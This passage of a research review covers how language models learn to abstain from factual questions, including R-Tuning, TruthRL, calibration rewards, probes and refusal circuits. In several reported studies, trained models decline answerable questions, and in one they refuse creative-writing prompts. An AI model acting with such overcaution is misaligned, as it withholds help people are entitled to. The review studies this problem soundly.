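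One experiment trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar training questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model answered familiar ones normally, but its answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

The experiment on trivia questions is more relevant to abstention. The team judged how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the original model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three versions:

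| Training answers | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No more "I don't know" than on familiar questions |

The random version controls for how often "I don't know" appears in the training data. The phrase appeared equally often for the last two models, but only one learned to use it selectively, so the effect depends on which examples carry the label.

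Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, but abstained when a wrong answer lost 3 points and abstaining lost none.

### Why a familiar name might escape the default

If a model learns to answer "I don't know" to questions about invented people, that answer may become its default for unfamiliar names. The model would then also abstain more on obscure real people. This would fit the PhantomBench results and the 82% refusal rate on weakly linked errors. Cheang and colleagues found some direct support using Kang and colleagues' measure of how well an input matches a layer's weights. Names behind weakly linked errors matched less well than names behind association errors.

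A question about Obama would seldom trigger the default, because his name produces a strong signal. The model would give whichever answer the signal favours, right or wrong, which could explain why refusal was about as common on association errors as on correct answers. But applying the mechanism to association errors is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not separate these errors from other mistakes, and they say their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions rather than partly familiar ones. The mechanism also doesn't easily explain why Cheang and colleagues' model refused nearly three in ten of the questions it had answered correctly.

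An unfamiliar name is also not always enough to trigger a default. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one of Darshan and colleagues' models answered "baseball" all three times, although the correct answer is football. Perhaps the model had learned little about Noto himself but associated Japanese names with baseball.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and linked surnames to facts such as birthplace. Each person's fact matched the one linked to their surname with probability ρ and was random otherwise. They trained small models on some of these people, then taught them to say "I don't know" about people they had not seen. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about other unseen people and recalled fewer facts about the people they had been trained on. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as those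 with 100 million.

This shows that a misleading association can weaken refusal training even when nothing else changes. But not every missing refusal was a failure of honest abstention. If the unknown people followed the same pattern, a guess based on surname at ρ = 0.9 would be right about nine times in ten, and a model should arguably make it. The associations were also with surnames, whereas Obama's link to Chicago comes from facts about Obama himself.

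A better test would train a model to say "I don't know" about invented people and to keep answering questions that it reliably gets right. The researchers would then pair questions about real people that the model had answered correctly with questions that had produced association errors, matching the names by how strongly they activate the model. If default refusal explains the results, the model should refuse both kinds of question equally often, and less often as the activation gets stronger. More refusals on the questions it had got wrong would mean that practice on nonsense had linked the model's behaviour to some signal of truth, as the latent-awareness view predicts.

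Cheang and colleagues' blocking method could then test whether the training made abstention the model's default. Suppose the trained model still says that Obama was born in Chicago, and researchers gradually weaken the flow of information from his name. If abstention is the default, "Chicago" should give way to "I don't know". If the model names another city instead, the training has not made abstention its default, and the 82% needs another explanation.

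## Does training on the model's own mistakes carry over better?

Cheang and colleagues used Llama's own mistakes as training examples, but training on one kind of mistake barely helped the model with the other. Their experiment was small. Other teams have trained on a much wider range of mistakes, then tested with a different subject, type of question or reason to abstain. If the own-errors view is right, training a model on its own mistakes should also help it recognise its likely mistakes on new subjects.

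### Adding "I am unsure"

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. When the trained model answers a new question, its confidence combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure".

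A label based on a single attempt is noisy, because if a model gets a question right half the time, chance decides whether it is trained to say it is sure. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and added "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers. This generally worked better, and choosing those questions doesn't require checking whether the answers are correct. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the question would get "I am sure".

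They tested transfer by training on half of the subjects in a dataset and testing on the other half. They scored each model by ranking its answers by confidence and averaging the accuracy at each cut-off. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the score would roughly equal the model's overall accuracy, so a model can also raise its score just by getting more answers right. ParaRel contains short factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

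| Model | ParaRel, new subjects: ordinary training → R-Tuning | MMLU, new subjects: ordinary training → R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 68.4 → 69.4 | 26.1 → 24.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 78.1 → 74.6 | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 64.1 → 77.3 | 67.4 → 77.4 |

R-Tuning helped in four of the six comparisons, but only the 13B model gained much. Part of the 13B model's gain on ParaRel is due to a weak baseline, since the ordinary 13B model scored 14 points below the ordinary 7B model. The smallest model scored near chance on MMLU, so it had little knowledge to be sure about.

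Zhang and colleagues also trained on a mix of five datasets and tested on a sixth, where R-Tuning again beat ordinary training. They conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. The results suggest some transfer to new subjects, at least in larger models, but the score mixes accuracy with ranking, so we can't tell how much of that transfer is better self-assessment.

### From ordinary mistakes to invented names

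In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction from the payphone experiment. They trained models on TriviaQA, a large set of ordinary trivia questions, and tested them on questions that nobody can answer.

The method tries to remove noisy labels. It trains a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model will answer correctly. The probe is little better than guessing on questions near its decision boundary, so the method discards the three quarters closest to that boundary. It then trains the model on the rest, teaching it to write "I don't know" where the probe predicts a mistake and the correct answer where it doesn't.

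The table shows how often each model abstained. In this version of R-Tuning, "I don't know" replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong. Every prompt, including those for the untrained models, contained three examples of abstention.

| Model and training | Invented entities | False premises | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 78.4% | 49.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 98.3% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
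| Llama 3 8B, filtered training | 98.2% | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, prompt only | 85.9% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | 78.2% | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, filtered training | 94.5% | 67.6% | 88.3% |

Training Llama on its own trivia mistakes was enough to make it abstain almost every time on three kinds of nonsense. Qwen improved less, especially on false premises. An and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to express uncertainty when a question contains familiar things, which fits the results on association errors.

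But these tests contain only unanswerable questions, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. Other results from the same study suggest that the trained models were often too reluctant to answer. One test used questions that Llama had answered correctly before training, taken from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The score combines how many of these Llama still got right with how many of its answers were right. It was 61.4 with the prompt alone, 47.0 after R-Tuning and 54.0 after filtered training. On trivia, the subject of the training, the score hardly changed, so the over-abstention appeared mainly on questions from other sources.

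The loss of correct answers was clearer when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Without abstention training, the model answered 71.2% of questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. Filtered training lowered these figures to 51.5% and 9.2%, losing about one right answer for every wrong one removed, whereas abstaining at random would have lost more than two. Keeping the ambiguous questions but using the same probe gave 67.3% and 13.0%, or about one right answer lost for every four wrong ones removed. Removing the noisy labels seems to have made the model abstain too often here.

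When An and colleagues increased the share of training questions with a normal answer, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A high abstention rate on nonsense may therefore partly reflect how often "I don't know" appeared in training.

### Removing what the model does not know

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that changes the other answers in the training data, to avoid teaching a model to state facts it cannot recall. The researchers split each training answer into separate claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim and had the untrained model answer each question twice. They counted a claim as known if the model recovered it from at least two of the questions and contradicted it on no more than two. Another model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or wrote a refusal if too little was left.

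Becker and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which makes it possible to calculate false refusals from their results.

| Test | Unanswerable questions refused: ordinary → rewritten answers | Answerable questions refused: ordinary → rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% → 64.1% | 11.5% → 22.5% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% → 66.3% | 11.7% → 26.6% |
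| Real questions with invented nouns | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24.2% → 47.3% |

On the false-premise test, refusals rose more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. On the other two tests, they rose only somewhat more on unanswerable questions. Some of the extra refusals may be honest, because a model this small can't answer many of the answerable questions. Others clearly were not, since the model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

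A controlled experiment from the same paper gives better evidence for the own-errors view. Becker and colleagues trained three models with the same 302 refusals and the same 1,777 prompts with answers, but varied the share of factual claims in those answers that the original model already knew. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims refused 214 times, the one trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims refused 13 times, and the one trained only on unknown claims refused 4 times. Examples of refusal evidently do little if the rest of the training teaches the model to state facts it doesn't know.

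### A separate judge of the answers

Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B's own errors in the two ways described earlier, for reinforcement learning with the answer-or-abstain score and for a separate selector that judges the unchanged model's answers.

Each reinforcement learning prompt stated a confidence threshold of 60%, 75% or 90%. The main tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which had not appeared in this training. They covered 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from Natural Questions. Terven and colleagues repeated the training three times with different random seeds. As a simple baseline, they included a filter that prompts the original model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True". They calibrated the filter and the selector on 500 separate TriviaQA questions.

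The table averages results over both thresholds and, for the trained systems, over all three runs. The score is the average per question, and a system that always abstains scores zero.

| System | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Answers wrong | Natural Questions: score | Answered | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
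| Best reinforcement-learning version | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated confidence filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter and made fewer mistakes. At 65%, both systems answered about 40% of questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. Almost all of the selector's extra answers came at 85%, where it answered 20.9% of questions and got 11.3% of those wrong, while the filter gave only two answers.

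More labels alone can't explain the selector's improvement. When Terven and colleagues used its 8,000 marked answers only to rescale the original model's score, the rescaled score performed the same as the filter. The selector must have learned something more about which question-and-answer pairs tend to be wrong.

Its ability to rank answers also carried over to Natural Questions, where its AUROC was 78.7%, compared with 64.8% for the original model's score. That gain was larger than on TriviaQA, where the AUROC rose from 77.9% to 85.2%. Its confidence levels carried over much less well. At the 85% threshold, the answers it accepted were right 88.7% of the time on TriviaQA but only 66.2% of the time on Natural Questions, which is why it scored below zero despite ranking answers better. Kamath and colleagues had found a similar problem with BERT, where the same confidence corresponded to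 different accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

The negative score also depends on the marking, which required an exact match with a listed answer. The researchers reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that this method had marked wrong. Correcting only the reviewed responses raised the selector's score on Natural Questions from −0.012 to −0.004, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.006. The selector may therefore be no worse than always abstaining on this dataset, but it showed no clear benefit. Its advantage over the filter on TriviaQA remained after the corrections.

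The reinforcement-learning results were less encouraging. All four versions scored better than the original model did when given the threshold in its prompt, but none beat the simple filter on TriviaQA. Terven and colleagues tested three changes to the training: comparing more replies at once, practising each question at several thresholds, and making the penalty depend on the stated threshold. Each change raised the average TriviaQA score, but it helped in some runs and hurt in others, and every interval for the effect included zero.

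The threshold also had little effect on how often the model answered. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points when the penalty depended on the threshold, and by 2.2 points when it did not. The scoring rule may explain some of this. Training compares replies to the same question, and a right answer always earns one point more than a wrong one. If every reply is an answer, changing the threshold τ shifts all the rewards equally and has no effect on learning. The model can learn to use the threshold only when some replies to a question are answers and others are abstentions.

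This was a small experiment, with 504 training questions for each version, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach honest abstention.

### Other rewards for abstaining

Larger experiments have had more success. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus one for a mistake. Training again compares replies to the same question, so abstaining earns more than the average reply whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. A reward that scores abstentions and mistakes the same doesn't favor abstaining over answering wrongly.

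They also tested a version of R-Tuning. The table shows average results over four sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
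| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

After R-Tuning, Llama abstained on nearly half of the questions, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than before. With TruthRL, it abstained about as often, and this removed far more wrong answers than right ones. Both methods learn from the model's own errors, so labels based on those errors are not enough to ensure that the model abstains mainly where it would be wrong.

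One likely reason is how this version of R-Tuning chose its labels. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the label only if all 256 were wrong. The model would therefore still learn to answer a question it got right once in 256 attempts. TruthRL instead favours abstaining when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. A penalty of one point reduced errors to 3% or less, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it abstained on every puzzle.

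Some of these abstentions were on puzzles the model could solve with more attempts. With a one-point penalty, it answered 77.5% of puzzles correctly and abstained on 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues let it try again up to 64 times until it answered, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. About four in five of the new answers were therefore correct, well above the 50% needed for answering to raise the expected score under this penalty. They trained and tested only on this type of puzzle, so the results are not evidence of transfer.

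Arora and colleagues did test transfer, by training on mathematics and testing on AbstentionBench. To prevent the model from getting stuck on constant abstention, their method maximises

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log P(not wrong)

for each problem, where c sets the level of caution. The first term falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the model always has a reason to keep some.

Under this objective, the model should attempt problems less often as its chance of being right falls, with no strict threshold below which it always abstains. Suppose that an attempt is right with probability p and the model can't tell good attempts from bad ones. Setting the derivative to zero shows that it should attempt the problem (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, up to a maximum of 100%. With c = 0.8, it should always attempt problems it gets right at least 80% of the time, but attempt those with a 50%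 chance 40% of the time and those with a 10% chance 22% of the time. Avoiding collapse this way therefore means accepting some guessing. In practice, the most cautious setting cut mistakes on competition mathematics from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only about 3 percentage points.

AbstentionBench covers six reasons to abstain: missing context, an answer nobody knows, a false premise, a subjective question, an ambiguous request, and an answer that has changed since training. Arora and colleagues used 8,220 of its questions, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The most cautious prompt gave the average F1 score of 0.677 mentioned earlier. A model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the combined questions, because it would abstain on every unanswerable one and 44.7% of its abstentions would be correct. The comparison is rough, since the reported score is an average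 over 20 datasets, but much of the improvement from more cautious prompts could come from abstaining more often on all questions, whether or not they can be answered.

### Stated confidence on new tasks

Instead of abstaining, a model can state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. A method called RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for both accuracy and calibration. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

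y − (y − q)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. When q = p, the average reward is p², so it still increases as the model is right more often.

RLCR improved calibration on both familiar and new tasks, but the remaining error on new tasks was "often high in an absolute sense". Damani and colleagues also found that a model could give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another. When Arora and colleagues used RLCR on mathematics, calibration kept improving after accuracy had started to fall. Perhaps the reward gives too little incentive to improve on hard problems, since raising the chance of a correct answer, p, from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to p², whereas a plain accuracy reward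 would rise by 0.10.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) found a similar pattern in an earlier paper, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to elementary mathematics problems, and it remained reasonably well calibrated when they changed the type of question. They also checked whether GPT-3 had learned a surface cue, such as treating problems with larger numbers as harder. Neither such cues nor simply repeating the probabilities it gave its own answers could explain its performance. This is good evidence that stated confidence can generalize, but it covers only mathematics.

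Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer from trivia to other tasks. Bigger models ranked questions better, but most of the confidence estimates were too low. Adding more varied training data improved calibration overall but made the models overconfident instead of underconfident. Training directly on the new tasks still worked better, so the researchers concluded that a significant gap remained.

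### Labels by error against labels by origin

Training on the model's own mistakes probably carries over better, though the evidence is indirect. An and colleagues' models abstained much more on most kinds of nonsense after training on trivia mistakes, whereas training Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem did not reduce the share of answerable questions it got wrong without abstaining. This may be because many trivia mistakes involve obscure names, which affect a model much as invented names do, while the payphone problem's missing telephone rate has little in common with a half-remembered date.

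The difference may be smaller than it looks, because An and colleagues did not pair their unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones. Becker and colleagues did, and found that much of the extra abstention was general reluctance to answer. The only direct comparison is Kamath and colleagues' experiment with BERT, in which predicting errors worked much better than predicting which dataset a question came from. To settle this for modern models, researchers could train one copy of a model to abstain on its own mistakes and another to abstain on the same number of invented names. They could then compare how well each copy separates its right answers from its wrong ones on a new subject.

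Even error labels become much less useful when the subject changes. A selector can still rank answers well, as Terven and colleagues' did, while its confidence in each answer becomes wrong. Resetting the threshold can partly fix this, and it takes far less data than training a selector. Terven and colleagues used 500 marked questions to calibrate theirs on TriviaQA, and a similar number from the new subject might be enough to stop the selector from accepting too many wrong answers. But someone would have to mark those answers for each new subject, and a general-purpose chatbot gets questions on subjects that nobody has prepared for.

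## What the training changes inside a language model

A model that abstains more after training on nonsense may have learned to detect nonsense, or it may have begun to act on a signal it already had. Both changes can produce the same answers, but examining the model's internal state can help tell them apart.

If the latent-awareness view is right, the training should barely change the signal but increase its influence on the answer. Most research on models' internals examines models as their developers released them, so it provides more evidence about which signals exist than about how training on nonsense changes them.

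### What a probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight and adds the products. The simplest way to choose the weights is to subtract the average state for answerable questions from the average state for unanswerable ones. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far a new state lies along it.

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) used a probe of this type on questions that break a formal rule, such as one asking for cot(−540°), which is undefined because it involves dividing by zero. Models often answered such questions anyway, giving 0 for cot(−540°). Yet in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible mathematics and programming questions from answerable ones before the model had written anything, with an average AUROC of 93.9%.

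A probe can score well without detecting impossibility, so controls are essential. Du and Hu also computed a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and it distinguished impossible from answerable mathematics with an average AUROC of 83.4%, presumably by picking up differences in topic and format. On word problems matched for length, the impossibility probe still reached 79.9%. Separating hard questions from easy ones gave only 61%, compared with 96% for impossible questions, so the probe wasn't just measuring difficulty.

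Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses the information. *Steering* tests this more directly. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the internal state while the model writes, and check whether its behaviour changes more than with a random direction of the same size. In Mistral 7B, adding the impossibility direction made the model treat answerable questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions that it had originally challenged. These effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than with random directions. Results in three other models were less consistent, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked for Qwen3-14B on mathematics. Strong steering may also have effects that the model's normal activity doesn't.

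The signal was already present in six models that had only been pretrained, with an average AUROC of about 98% on mathematics. This is good evidence for the first step of the latent-awareness view, but only for flaws that follow from formal rules. When Du and Hu tried to make models challenge answerable questions about a passage, their steering did only 4 to 24 points better than a random direction.

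### Why recognition may not prevent an answer

The commit-abstain circuit offers a possible explanation for models that recognise a flaw and answer anyway. Nguyen and colleagues looked at each model just before it wrote its first word. They took the highest score among words that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 words that typically begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

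The team tested ten models on three benchmarks: questions with no known answer, SQuAD 2.0, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 81.1%. But it still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, so the margin is roughly a sum of contributions. If early parts add 6 and late parts subtract 4, the margin is 2 and the model answers. On unanswerable questions, contributions in favour of answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it abstained, later layers then pushed the margin down sharply. When it answered, that push came later and was too weak to cancel the earlier contributions. These contributions count only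 direct effects on the first word, so they leave out the effect of an early part that detects a missing premise and passes this on to a later part.

Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each part of the model to find which parts matter. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open or close them all. The circuit consisted of the parts whose gates resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2% of all parts.

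Strengthening the parts of the circuit that favour abstention made the models more cautious overall. With moderate amplification, they answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions instead of 29.6%, but declined 41.5% of answerable ones instead of 32.0%. Removing the parts that supposedly favour answering made models answer many questions they had previously declined, and lowered the AUROC by 17 points on average. Those parts evidently help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than simply favouring answers.

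The team then trained a small separate network, or policy, that uses the individual contributions, instead of their sum, to decide whether to abstain. The table compares this policy with the sign of the margin. The first four rows cover the held-out test questions.

| Measure | Margin | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for answerability | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| Correct decisions | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
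| Unanswerable questions answered | 29.6% | about 24.5% |
| Correct decisions on SelfAware | 67.0% | 76.1% |
| Correct decisions on HotpotQA | 87.0% | 91.6% |

The 24.5% follows from the other figures if the two kinds of question were equally common. Most of the improvement therefore came from the models answering questions they had wrongly declined before, which is surprising for a method meant to reduce invented answers.

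The policy transferred to SelfAware and HotpotQA without further training, and improved decisions in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The two largest models had their own policies, trained on the original benchmarks. However, SelfAware closely resembles the training benchmark of questions with no known answer, and HotpotQA closely resembles the multi-step one, except that it replaces the necessary documents with misleading ones. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their study of the circuit can't establish whether a model has any internal signal that such an answer is wrong.

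### Familiar names

For questions about facts, models have a different kind of signal, which depends on whether they recognise a name. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Researchers traced the start of this reply to a group of *features*, which are directions that each respond to a recognisable pattern. These "can't answer" features seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that switch them off, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

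The same thing can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the one that introduced AlexNet, which Karpathy did not write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, apparently enough to switch off the default. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline. This account is incomplete, because activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

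Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that responded only to known items, or only to unknown ones, in all four categories. One feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

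These features exist in the base version of Gemma, before any chat training, but they also affected refusals in the chat version. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every question about unknown items. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

This fits the latent-awareness view well, because later training appears to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Gemma's developers say they tried to reduce false statements by including examples that encourage refusals in its chat training. Ferrando and colleagues did not vary those examples, so their results don't show whether training on nonsense alone would have made the connection.

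The signal they found also tracks familiarity more than correctness. A language model reads from left to right, so its internal state at a name cannot depend on the words that follow. At "Jordan", the feature responds the same way whether the sentence continues "was born in" or "was married to", even if the model knows only one of the two facts. The labels have the same limitation, since a film still counts as known if the model gets its director and year right but its length wrong. Cheang and colleagues found that the internal states behind right answers overlap with those behind association errors, which is also consistent with a familiarity signal.

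Ferrando and colleagues also searched the model's internal state at the end of the question for features that directly predict mistakes. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 73.2%. It also responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in ordinary text, so it may represent the general idea of something unknown. The test questions included both familiar and unfamiliar items, and that difference may account for some of the 73.2%.

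### One signal or several?

Practice on nonsense is more likely to help with knowledge gaps if different reasons for abstaining share an internal signal. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. They built pairs that differ only in the part that calls for abstention:

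| Reason to abstain | Abstain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Knowledge limit | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan |

For each reason, they computed a direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B. Directions from unmatched collections of questions had weaker effects, probably because they also captured irrelevant differences in wording and topic.

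At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.16 between the directions for ambiguity and knowledge limits, 0.19 between those for knowledge limits and harm, and 0.09 between those for ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is larger than chance but still small. Even for the most similar pair, less than 4% of either direction's squared length lies along the other (0.19² ≈ 0.036).

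Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on knowledge limits but barely affected abstention on harmful requests. Subtracting either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of abstention. For example, the model expressed uncertainty about who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, but named a fictional actress after the team subtracted the harm direction. A change meant to reduce safety refusals could therefore also weaken abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge.

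But the knowledge-limit questions all used fictional names, so the direction may largely measure whether a name is unfamiliar. We can't use it to learn what happens inside the model when the model gets a fact about a real person wrong. Itai and colleagues also built the test pairs the same way as the pairs they used to compute the directions, and did not try other kinds of question.

Other researchers measured very different amounts of overlap with safety refusal. Du and Hu's impossibility direction had an average cosine of 0.09 with the safety-refusal direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported cosines of 0.70 to 0.79, although it too used matched prompts, mostly about fictional or unsupported things.

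How the teams chose their questions probably explains much of the gap. Son and colleagues kept a set of prompts only if all six of their models refused both the unanswerable and the harmful version and answered the matched controls, so their directions include whatever accompanies a decision to refuse. Du and Hu's models almost never refused impossible questions outright, so their direction mostly reflects recognising that a question is impossible. When Du and Hu compared impossible questions that models challenged with ones they answered, the direction they found had a cosine of about 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. Recognising a problem and declining to answer appear to be partly separate inside these models.

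The overlap Son and colleagues found was also lopsided. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions, but a probe trained on the knowledge questions correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the requests, where guessing would give 50%.

### Before and after training

Son and colleagues also trained three of their models on knowledge-based refusals and then on safety refusals. Measures of the models' internal representations hardly changed. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine between the two directions fell from 0.79 to 0.75, and a probe's accuracy at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones rose from 94.7% to 96.0%. The changes in the other two models were even smaller.

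This seems to suggest that the training used signals that already existed, but the team kept only the unanswerable and harmful prompts that the untrained models already refused. The comparison therefore leaves out any prompt that a model began to refuse only after training, where a change in the signal or its influence would matter most. Li and Gu avoided this problem in the payphone experiment and still found a stable signal, though only for mathematics problems.

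Evidence from inside the models therefore gives the latent-awareness view good support for impossible calculations, missing information and unfamiliar names, but much weaker support for false beliefs about familiar subjects. Ferrando and colleagues reached 73.2%, and Cheang and colleagues reached 69% on association errors, which suggests a weak signal at best. Neither team tested whether training a model to be unsure on nonsense makes it act on that signal.

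Researchers could find out by adding an internal measurement to the test proposed earlier, in which a model trained to abstain on invented people answers questions about equally familiar real people. They would first compute the direction in the model's activations that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If removing that direction after training eliminated the extra abstentions, the training would have linked a signal of likely error to abstaining. If removing the unfamiliar-name direction eliminated them instead, the model would only have become better at declining questions about unfamiliar people.

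## Can refusal and deferral rely on trained uncertainty?

*Deferral* means passing a case to a person or another system instead of answering it. A company might let a chatbot answer most questions and send the ones it is unsure about to staff. For this to work, the chatbot has to be unsure about the ordinary questions it would get wrong, since customers rarely ask about things that don't exist, such as invented festivals. It also has to stay unsure about those questions after later training, and it shouldn't send staff many questions it would have answered correctly.

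Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 factual questions right. Half of its 300 mistakes are weakly linked errors, where it recalls little about the subject, and half are association errors, where it recalls something strong but misleading. This mix is invented, but Cheang and colleagues measured the refusal rates in the table after training Llama 3 8B to refuse weakly linked errors.

| Answer without refusal training | Questions | Refusal rate | Deferred | Still answered |
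|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 29.5% | 207 | 493 |
| Weakly linked error | 150 | 82% | 123 | 27 |
| Association error | 150 | 28% | 42 | 108 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **37%** | **372** | **628** |

The model defers about 372 questions, about 207 of which it would have answered correctly. Deferring them lowers the error rate among its answers only from 30% to about 21%, and four in five of the remaining mistakes are association errors.

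If the staff always answer correctly, the company avoids 165 mistakes by reviewing 372 questions, so deferral is worthwhile only if a review costs less than 44% of what a mistake costs. That threshold would be 30% if questions were chosen at random and 100% with a perfect signal, so the trained refusals achieve only a fifth of the possible improvement over chance. If the staff get 10% of the deferred questions wrong, the whole system makes about 172 mistakes per 1,000 questions, compared with 300 without deferral.

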